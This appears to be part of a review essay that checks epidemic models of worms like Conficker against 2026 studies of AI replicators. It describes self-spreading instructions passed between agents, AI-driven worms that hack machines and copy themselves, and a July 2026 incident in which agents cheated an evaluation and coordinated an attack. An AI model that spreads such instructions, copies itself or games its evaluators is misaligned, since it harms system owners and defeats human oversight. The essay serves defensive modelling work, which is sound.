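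Asghari and colleagues had to leave two countries, Malaysia and India, out of the Delft study, and these may also have mattered more as time went on. According to Lemos, Malaysia was among the three largest sources of Conficker traffic in F-Secure's data in 2016, and India had more infections than the United States in data from Check Point, another security company.

### Why it took so long

Explanations of Conficker's persistence tend to start with unpatched machines. The Rendon Group cites an estimate by the security firm Qualys that around 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. It also says that millions of counterfeit copies of Windows had no access to the patch. Asghari and colleagues note that Microsoft consistently promised security updates for unlicensed copies too, but that their owners often turned updates off because they feared one would disable the software.

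The Delft team divided each country's infection peak by the share of its computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. Software piracy and a general index of technological development together accounted for 78% of the remaining variation between countries. Holding development constant, countries with high piracy rates had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. But higher peaks were not associated with slower declines. Belarus, for example, had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of all.

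Infected machines were also harder to patch than healthy ones, because Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked access to security companies' websites. A standard epidemic model applies a given removal rate to all infected hosts, but Conficker disabled the main automatic means of removal. The worm otherwise did little that an owner would notice, so many machines probably had no other means of removal.

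Reinfection slowed the decline further, at least in organisations. Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure told eWeek about companies that had made a huge effort to clean a large network "only to have it reinfected in hours". Conficker B could return without using the Windows flaw, so even a fully patched machine could be reinfected. Märtens and colleagues add that companies routinely restore computers from saved system images, which can bring back the original flaw. Restoring these images has much the same effect as the arrival of new vulnerable servers, one possible reason Code Red had gained strength with each monthly return. How much reinfection contributed worldwide is unknown, because the sinkhole counts cannot separate it from slow cleaning. Most infected machines were on consumer networks, where one computer had fewer neighbours to reinfect than in an office.

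Slow replacement seems to account best for the pace of the decline. Joe Stewart, a member of the Working Group, told Lemos that owners of old and often pirated computers had no reason to fix them. "So we just have to wait for hard drive failure," he said. The Delft data fit this explanation well. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace them.

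One weakness of the comparison is that the market shares came from page views on a sample of websites. Page views undercount old computers that are still in use but rarely go online, so the old systems seem to have disappeared faster than they did. National decay rates for the worm and for the two Windows versions were also only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.26. The replacement of old computers can explain why the worm lasted for years, but evidently not why some countries got rid of it twice as fast as others.

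All of this happened because providers had little incentive to spend money on support calls about a worm that the sinkholes had made harmless to most of its hosts. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker in February 2014 because the threat was low and a handful of alerts a day was not worth the effort, though it continued to pass on reports from others (Jisc, 2014). Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that they did warn customers about Conficker, but that some ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning.

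A machine that had kept Conficker for years was probably open to other malware, so the threat was somewhat greater than it looked. In six weeks of sinkhole data from late 2014, Asghari and colleagues found Conficker at 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program. Changing and shared addresses may have inflated the overlap, but it was still 6% when the lists were matched day by day.

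Incentives are hard to include in an epidemic model because the removal rate then depends on how dangerous people think the infection is. The two-factor model does not allow for people losing interest, as they did after both Code Red and Conficker. Awareness of Conficker peaked in the spring of 2009, when infections were still increasing, and had largely faded by the time a million machines were left to clean.

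### Unexpected in what sense?

*Defying Experts, Rogue Computer Code Still Lurks*, a press report that Webster reposted in 2009, described Conficker as a shock to the many experts who had believed infections on this scale were a thing of the past. They were surprised mainly that a worm could still spread worldwide, five years after the last big outbreaks. It was already well known that an old worm could linger. SophosLabs was still receiving email from computers infected with the five-year-old MyDoom worm, according to eWeek's *Why the Conficker Worm Is Still Plaguing Windows Users*. As early as 2010, some members of the Working Group doubted that complete removal had ever been a realistic goal.

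Conficker's persistence was unexpected only relative to models whose removal rates came from the first hours or days of an outbreak. The general SIR model allows an infection to last for decades if removal is slow enough, and with suitable parameters it fitted Conficker's worldwide curve almost perfectly. Nor does the persistence contradict Zou and colleagues' claim that countermeasures eventually eliminate worms, since the claim gives no date. The models could produce the right shape of curve, but nobody could have known in advance what removal rate to use.

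Conficker became endemic in the ordinary sense that it has persisted for a long time. Epidemiologists often use the word more strictly, for a steady level at which new infections replace the ones that end, as in the plateau of the SIS model. Conficker did not meet that standard worldwide between 2010 and 2014, when it was losing more than a third of its hosts every year. In the fitted models of Märtens and colleagues, it infected six or seven new machines in late 2011 for every ten that owners cleaned, but the true figure could have been close to zero if there was no reinfection.

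Conficker in those years is more accurately described as a large number of long-lasting infections that slowly declined. The stricter meaning may fit some places where the decline stalled, particularly office networks where one neglected computer kept infecting the rest.

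## Epidemic models of AI replicators, checked against the worm record

Code Red, Slammer and Conficker were fixed programs that researchers could read. AI replicators are harder to model because their next action depends on a language model's output, and because the term "AI replicator" refers to two different things.

One kind of AI replicator is a set of instructions that spreads between AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files, sending messages and running programs. An agent reads the instructions, adopts them and passes them to other agents, but stays on its own machine. The other kind is an AI system that breaks into new machines and starts working copies of itself there. This is closer to a scanning worm, except that each copy needs a computer powerful enough to run a language model, or a connection to one.

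### An R0 that counts one cycle

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading instructions in an isolated network on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents. The 2,250 trials covered five language models. A trial succeeded if the targeted agent stored the instructions permanently, carried out a test action after a restart and passed the instructions on. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the model.

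To project an outbreak, they assumed that every infected agent meets five others in each "interaction cycle". They multiplied five by the success rate to get a value between 2.0 and 4.2, which they labeled R0. They then ran an SIS model with 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, and assumed that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Infection settled at 95–97% of all agents.

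These R0 values count the infections one agent causes in a single cycle, whereas a reproduction number usually counts those it causes for as long as it is infected. With 5% cleaned per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and one agent would infect 40 to 84 others in that time if it never ran out of clean contacts. The paper also gives a lifetime ratio of 21 to 32, which is lower because it uses continuous rates, under which some of a cycle's new infections come from agents infected earlier in the same cycle.

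The distinction matters near the threshold. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, the infection reaches about 90% of agents in the equations, because each infection lasts so long. The per-cycle figure is only 0.63, which wrongly suggests that the outbreak will die out.

The projection is in cycles rather than hours, so it does not forecast speed. For the most compliant model, the paper puts near-total infection at about five cycles in one passage and seven or eight in another. Five is too few because the infected population grows at most 5.2-fold per cycle. At that rate, one infected agent becomes about 3,800 after five cycles, a tenth of the population.

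The success rate is also an imperfect input for the formula. It can understate spread, because an agent can pass the instructions on without carrying out the test action. When the researchers stopped agents from running unapproved commands, the overall success rate fell to zero, which would have given an R0 of zero, but agents still stored the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. The rate can also overstate spread, because each trial allowed up to three attempts. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% to 62%, which would put the per-cycle figure between 1.1 and 3.1.

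Zhang, Wei and colleagues found some evidence that most installations are vulnerable. In their tests, a built-in setting that isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the machine stopped the spread completely. None of the 82 public configuration files they could read had it switched on, but only 14 of the 104 files they collected came from active deployments. They expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than those in their tests, partly because people may notice odd requests and step in.

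### Who infected whom

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) replaced the assumed contacts with simulated ones. The researchers wrote schedules of office and household tasks for personal assistants that never talk to each other but read documents other assistants have written. In the main experiments, a server run by the attacker restored a clean copy of the instructions at each step. The three largest simulations had 30 assistants each and started with three infected documents. The researchers ran each one once with four language models and worked out from the logs which assistant had infected which:

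| Language model | Average infected by each early case (number of early cases) | Average for cases in steps 16–30 | Share of assistants infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 (19) | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 (25) | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 (30) | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 (29) | 0.68 | 90–100% |

Tracing transmission improves on assuming five contacts, but the numbers are small, as the researchers acknowledge. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early figure would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

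The later fall below 1 is not very informative, because any outbreak that runs out of hosts will show the same pattern. Each infected assistant has at most one source, and the 103 early cases caused about 171 of at most 286 infections in the 12 runs, so the other 215 cases had to average about half an infection each or less.

These figures are also not comparable with the 2.0 to 4.2 from *AgentWorm*. Nobody cleaned the assistants' memories, so each infection lasted until the simulation ended, and the number of uninfected assistants fell from the start.

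The infection spread unevenly. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, which is small when a few hosts cause most of the infections. It was 0.37 for Kimi, within the range for SARS and COVID-19, and over 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which means there was no superspreading.

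Superspreading makes it much harder to forecast whether a single introduction will spread or die out. In a standard branching model with a reproduction number of 2, one introduction dies out about 20% of the time if hosts differ only by chance in how many others they infect, but almost 70% of the time with superspreading at a dispersion parameter of 0.4. A projection that treats all agents as identical, such as the one for OpenClaw, cannot reproduce this effect.

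Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps. The researchers attribute this to limited exposure. In their smaller simulations, when a clean assistant opened a document, the document was infected 18–55% of the time, depending on the model, but the assistant adopted the instructions in 69–100% of those cases. The explanation is plausible, but a population of 30 could hardly have shown exponential growth anyway, because going from three infected assistants to half the population takes little more than two doublings.

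Documents also stayed infectious after their authors finished with them. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. In another run, a chain of infections stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. Clearing an assistant's memory would therefore not end an outbreak, much as cleaning one office computer did not stop Conficker from reinfecting it. A model with only susceptible, infected and removed hosts does not account for these documents.

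### Copies that fade

Every standard epidemic model of a worm assumes that later copies are as infectious as the first, which was true of Code Red. The assumption may not hold for AI replicators that spread as text, because the text can lose content each time a language model rewrites it, and later copies may then be less infectious.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* includes a test of one language model without the attacker's server. The instructions reached a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 12%. Infected assistants left the instructions out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step, and out of about 65% at the second and third. Zhang, Wei and colleagues likewise found that instructions became vaguer when agents passed them on in their own words, but not when agents shared a link or an add-on. Extrapolating from early growth would overstate how far such instructions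 can spread.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass on by persuasion. When the first infected agent could reach only one other, spread often failed at the second step. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. In the OpenClaw tests, by contrast, the strongest written rules only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. Susceptibility evidently depends on the particular text, so modellers cannot simply reuse a rate measured for one attack in a model of another.

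### Thresholds without measured rates

Two further models concern the conditions under which an outbreak can start. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, ask how one agent's unsafe plan could become the behaviour of a whole group. In the simplest version of their model,

R0 = d q

where d is the average number of other agents that receive the plan while the first agent is still following it, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. This is a lifetime figure, so 1 is the right threshold.

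Wu and colleagues measured something close to q. In 20 test scenarios, four language models took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they were told to continue an unsafe task already in progress. If q were 40–95%, an outbreak would need each affected agent to pass its plan to between 1.1 and 2.5 others before someone corrected it. But taking a harmful action is not the same as passing the plan on, and d remains unmeasured. Wu and colleagues say that R0 cannot be read directly from their benchmark.

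The model also treats starting an outbreak separately from spreading one. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a spontaneous deviation, the chance of at least one in 10,000 independent decisions is 63%. A small test cannot detect a rate that low. An AI model that did nothing harmful in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model the number of active AI systems, N, that cooperate to add more of themselves. Additions can be new copies or existing systems that the group recruits. In each interval of length τ, the group makes one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κN systems, and a fraction μ is lost in the same interval:

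τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate measured with a test group of N₀ agents, and β sets how much a larger group helps. The ratio κp(N)/μ is the equivalent of the reproduction number in worm models. It rises with N, so a small group can shrink while a large group of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Code Red had no such minimum group size, since a single copy was enough to start an outbreak.

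In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. These values give a critical size of 463 agents. Growth just above that threshold would be slow, because the reproduction number rises from 0.5 for 16 agents to 1 for 463 and only 1.4 for 10,000.

The critical size of 463 is an illustration, and Crawley and Tanaka say they are not making precise predictions. It is also extremely sensitive to β, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. At 32 agents, twice the size of the test group, the two values of β give predicted success rates of 12.2% and 11.1%, and it would take several thousand trials to distinguish them reliably. The proposal to measure success in gradually larger groups is sensible, but extrapolating from the smaller groups could give badly wrong results.

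### What the replication experiments measured

Two experiments from 2026 provide evidence on self-copying AI systems, although neither was designed to estimate an epidemic model. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm used a freely available language model to work out a separate attack for each target. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of infection had seven generations, and the average run reached about five.

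Single attempts were much less reliable. The worm gained full control of a machine in 44% of attempts, and then installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. Difficult machines count for more in the 44% figure because the worm tried them more often. With each machine counted equally, the rate was 52–55%. The first attempt on each machine matters most for early growth, so 44% is probably too low.

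Other conditions also favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran defensive software, and the researchers supplied the computing power from a shared pool.

The number of infected machines grew linearly at first and then more slowly, without the early acceleration of an SI curve. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and to the remaining machines being harder to infect. The initial linear growth could come from the small network, from queues for the language model, or from the way copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same one. The averaged curve is not enough to distinguish these effects.

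Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a report from the research group Palisade Research, tested single steps. They gave an agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable machine and counted a success when the agent had installed a language model there that answered requests. Their headline rates exclude runs in which the agent refused the task:

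| Attacking model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |

An epidemic model generally needs the right-hand column, because an agent that refuses infects nothing. The left-hand column is better if an attacker has removed the AI model's tendency to refuse, which is possible when its weights are public.

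The Claude and GPT figures also cover only one generation, because those agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An outbreak that began with Claude Opus 4.6 would have continued with Qwen, whose success rate was 19%.

In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per step. If each copy attacked easy targets one at a time, with each attempt taking 54 minutes and a third succeeding, K would be about 0.37 per hour and the doubling time just under two hours, five times as long as Code Red's. This estimate is rough because a copy might run several attacks at once, and because Air and colleagues told the agent where each target was.

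Finding targets could take much longer than attacking them. If vulnerable machines were as sparse as Code Red's victims, at one address in 11,900, a copy that spent 54 minutes on every address would need more than a year to reach one. A practical replicator would have to search quickly by ordinary means and use the language model only on promising targets. The contact rate would then depend on the speed of both the search and the attack, and the experiment measured only the attack, which is slower.

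### The worm questions

The four models rely on assumptions at most of the points where worm models went wrong:

| Model | Contact rate | Vulnerable population | What limits growth | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | assumed: five a cycle | assumed: all 40,000 | running out of clean agents | assumed constant: 5% or 50% a cycle |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | set by the simulated tasks | known: 30 assistants | exposure, then running out of clean assistants | none |
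| Wu and colleagues | not measured | not specified | nothing in the simplest version | not measured |
| Crawley and Tanaka | assumed: one joint attempt per interval | effectively unlimited | nothing | assumed constant |

A worm's contact rate followed from two physical quantities, its scan rate and the number of vulnerable hosts. The figure of "five contacts per cycle" for AI agents has no comparable basis. An agent in a busy group chat might reach hundreds of others in an hour, while one that drafts letters for a single person might reach none.

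As with the worms, early growth would not necessarily reveal a wrong assumption. In the *AgentWorm* equations for the most compliant model, the infected population initially grows 2.6-fold per cycle with five contacts and half the infected agents cleaned per cycle. It grows at almost exactly the same rate with two contacts and only 5% cleaned, but the infection settles at 58% of agents in the first case and 95% in the second.

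Shared resources are the most obvious gap in epidemic models of self-copying systems. Slammer filled the network links it depended on, and an AI worm would probably run short of GPUs, the processors that run language models. In Guan and colleagues' test network, only five of the 33 machines had the role of GPU machines, but the worm did not depend on capturing them because it could use a shared pool. The researchers note that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one suitable machine. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up its language model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

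A model could include this limit by adapting the Slammer models that count infected networks instead of infected hosts. If each captured GPU machine can support a fixed number of attacks an hour, shared by all the copies that rely on it, copies on ordinary machines would extend the worm's reach without adding attacks. Growth would then depend on the number of captured GPU machines, and a model that counted every infected machine as an equal attacker would overestimate that growth. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers.

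A constant removal rate is no safer an assumption for AI replicators than it was for Conficker. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes a replication takes with the median of ten days companies take to detect an intrusion. The gap shows why defenders might fall behind, but ten days would be a poor estimate of how long an AI copy survives. An owner might notice within hours that an expensive GPU was running someone else's work, while a copy on a neglected machine could last for years. Many copies can also be removed at once. If thousands of agents use the same hosted language model, its provider can change their susceptibility in one day, which a fixed percentage per cycle cannot describe.

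### Targets that change and copies that pay

The SI model treats the number of vulnerable hosts, N, as fixed, but with an attacker that adapts, N depends on time and effort. Guan and colleagues added three machines whose flaws were published only after their language model's training ended. When the worm could read the published advisories, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Each newly published flaw could therefore increase N until owners install the patch.

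Better language models would enlarge it too. In the Palisade Research tests, success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A forecast based on success rates from early 2026 would probably underestimate an outbreak with current models, at least against equally easy targets.

Effort has a similar effect on spreading instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 109 trial runs to develop a text that spread reliably among assistants using GPT-OSS-120B. For assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 runs and about $200 in model use. After the first 571 of those runs, Luna might have looked nearly immune. In these epidemic models, "susceptible" therefore means susceptible to the best attack found so far.

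N is still finite. Many machines have no weakness that a given model can exploit, and Guan and colleagues' worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of a network in which every machine was vulnerable. A more realistic model would sort hosts by how many attempts they withstand. The worm would infect the least resistant hosts first, and its growth would slow well before it had tried everything. Fitting a single N to the early curve would then underestimate how many hosts the worm could eventually infect.

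A self-copying system may also pay for computers instead of breaking into them, and then it needs no vulnerable hosts at all. Air and colleagues put the rent for a GPU able to run their smaller models at $1–2 an hour. Suppose each copy earns e dollars an hour, costs c to run and needs F dollars to start another. If it spends its whole surplus on new copies,

dN/dt = N (e − c)/F

This growth is also exponential, but it is driven by profit instead of infection. The population grows when e is greater than c, regardless of whether computers are patched. Growth stops when there is no more demand for the copies' work, when no more computers are available to rent, or when providers close the accounts. Crawley and Tanaka's equation could include this route because it counts additions from any source, but hacking success would be the wrong quantity to measure.

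If a replicator used both methods, its total growth might not show how much came from each, as with Conficker's three routes. A patch would stop only one of the two methods.

### The July 2026 incident

The closest thing to field data comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13, and that within four hours they had developed a general way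 to cheat on the evaluation. Wu and colleagues cite the investigation's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

None of the four models takes its parameters from this incident, though Wu et al. and Crawley and Tanaka both cite it as a reason for their work. Wu et al. do not claim to have established the incident's causes, and Crawley and Tanaka describe their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed such a takeoff.

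Fitting an epidemic model would be difficult even with complete logs. The agents shared a board, so one message could reach hundreds of readers at once, whereas a server infected with Code Red had to find each victim separately. The number of participants also depended on how many agents OpenAI had started, so the model would have to allow for a changing population. The 58% obtained by dividing 700 by 1,200 is not an adoption rate, because it doesn't account for when each agent saw the plan or whether it had already thought of something similar.

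That last possibility has no counterpart among worms, because every Code Red infection came from an outside source. Agents that run the same language model on similar tasks may find the same forbidden shortcut independently. Wu and colleagues mention independent discovery and shared inputs as alternative explanations for how the agents came to use the same board. A rising count of participants could therefore reflect contagion, repeated invention or both. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what each agent had read before it changed its behaviour.

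Other reports from outside the laboratory count messages. Wu and colleagues cite about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers, found within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These figures are like counts of a worm's scans with no scan rate. They show attempts to influence agents, but not how many agents complied or passed anything on.

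### What the models are good for

The best argument for epidemic models is that they show which quantities to measure and which defences can work. In the OpenClaw tests, blocking commands prevented the harmful action but hardly affected the spread, which is easy to miss without separate terms for infection and damage. In the same model, cleaning half the infected agents per cycle stops an outbreak when each agent has one contact per cycle, but not when it has two. That is a good reason to limit contacts as well as clean faster, even if nobody knows the real contact rate.

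Before Slammer appeared, simple growth arithmetic gave a useful warning that a worm could spread across the internet in 15 minutes. But that forecast relied on known quantities such as packet sizes and connection speeds. A similar forecast for AI replicators would need the time per attack, the number of attacks a GPU can support and the share of reachable machines that have a GPU. The experiments have begun to measure the time per attack.

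The models' main weakness is their numbers. The projection of 95% infected follows from an assumed contact rate, an assumed cleaning rate and the assumption that every agent is alike. The critical population of 463 could as easily be in the thousands. Planning defences around either figure would repeat the mistake of using parameters chosen to make a curve look right, this time without even an outbreak to fit.

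The models may also lead people to focus on the wrong process. If agents mostly invent the same bad idea independently, cutting the links between them will help less than an epidemic model predicts. If self-copying systems mostly rent their computers, patching will not stop them. These objections seem stronger for long forecasts than for short ones, because adaptation, new flaws and human responses take time.

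Researchers could test the short forecasts now, because Guan and colleagues recorded 15 week-long outbreaks under the same conditions. Fitting a model to the first two days of each run and forecasting the other five would show whether it can predict spread even through a small, undefended network. A second set of runs in which the worm had to capture its own GPUs would show whether the forecasts stay accurate when computing power is scarce.
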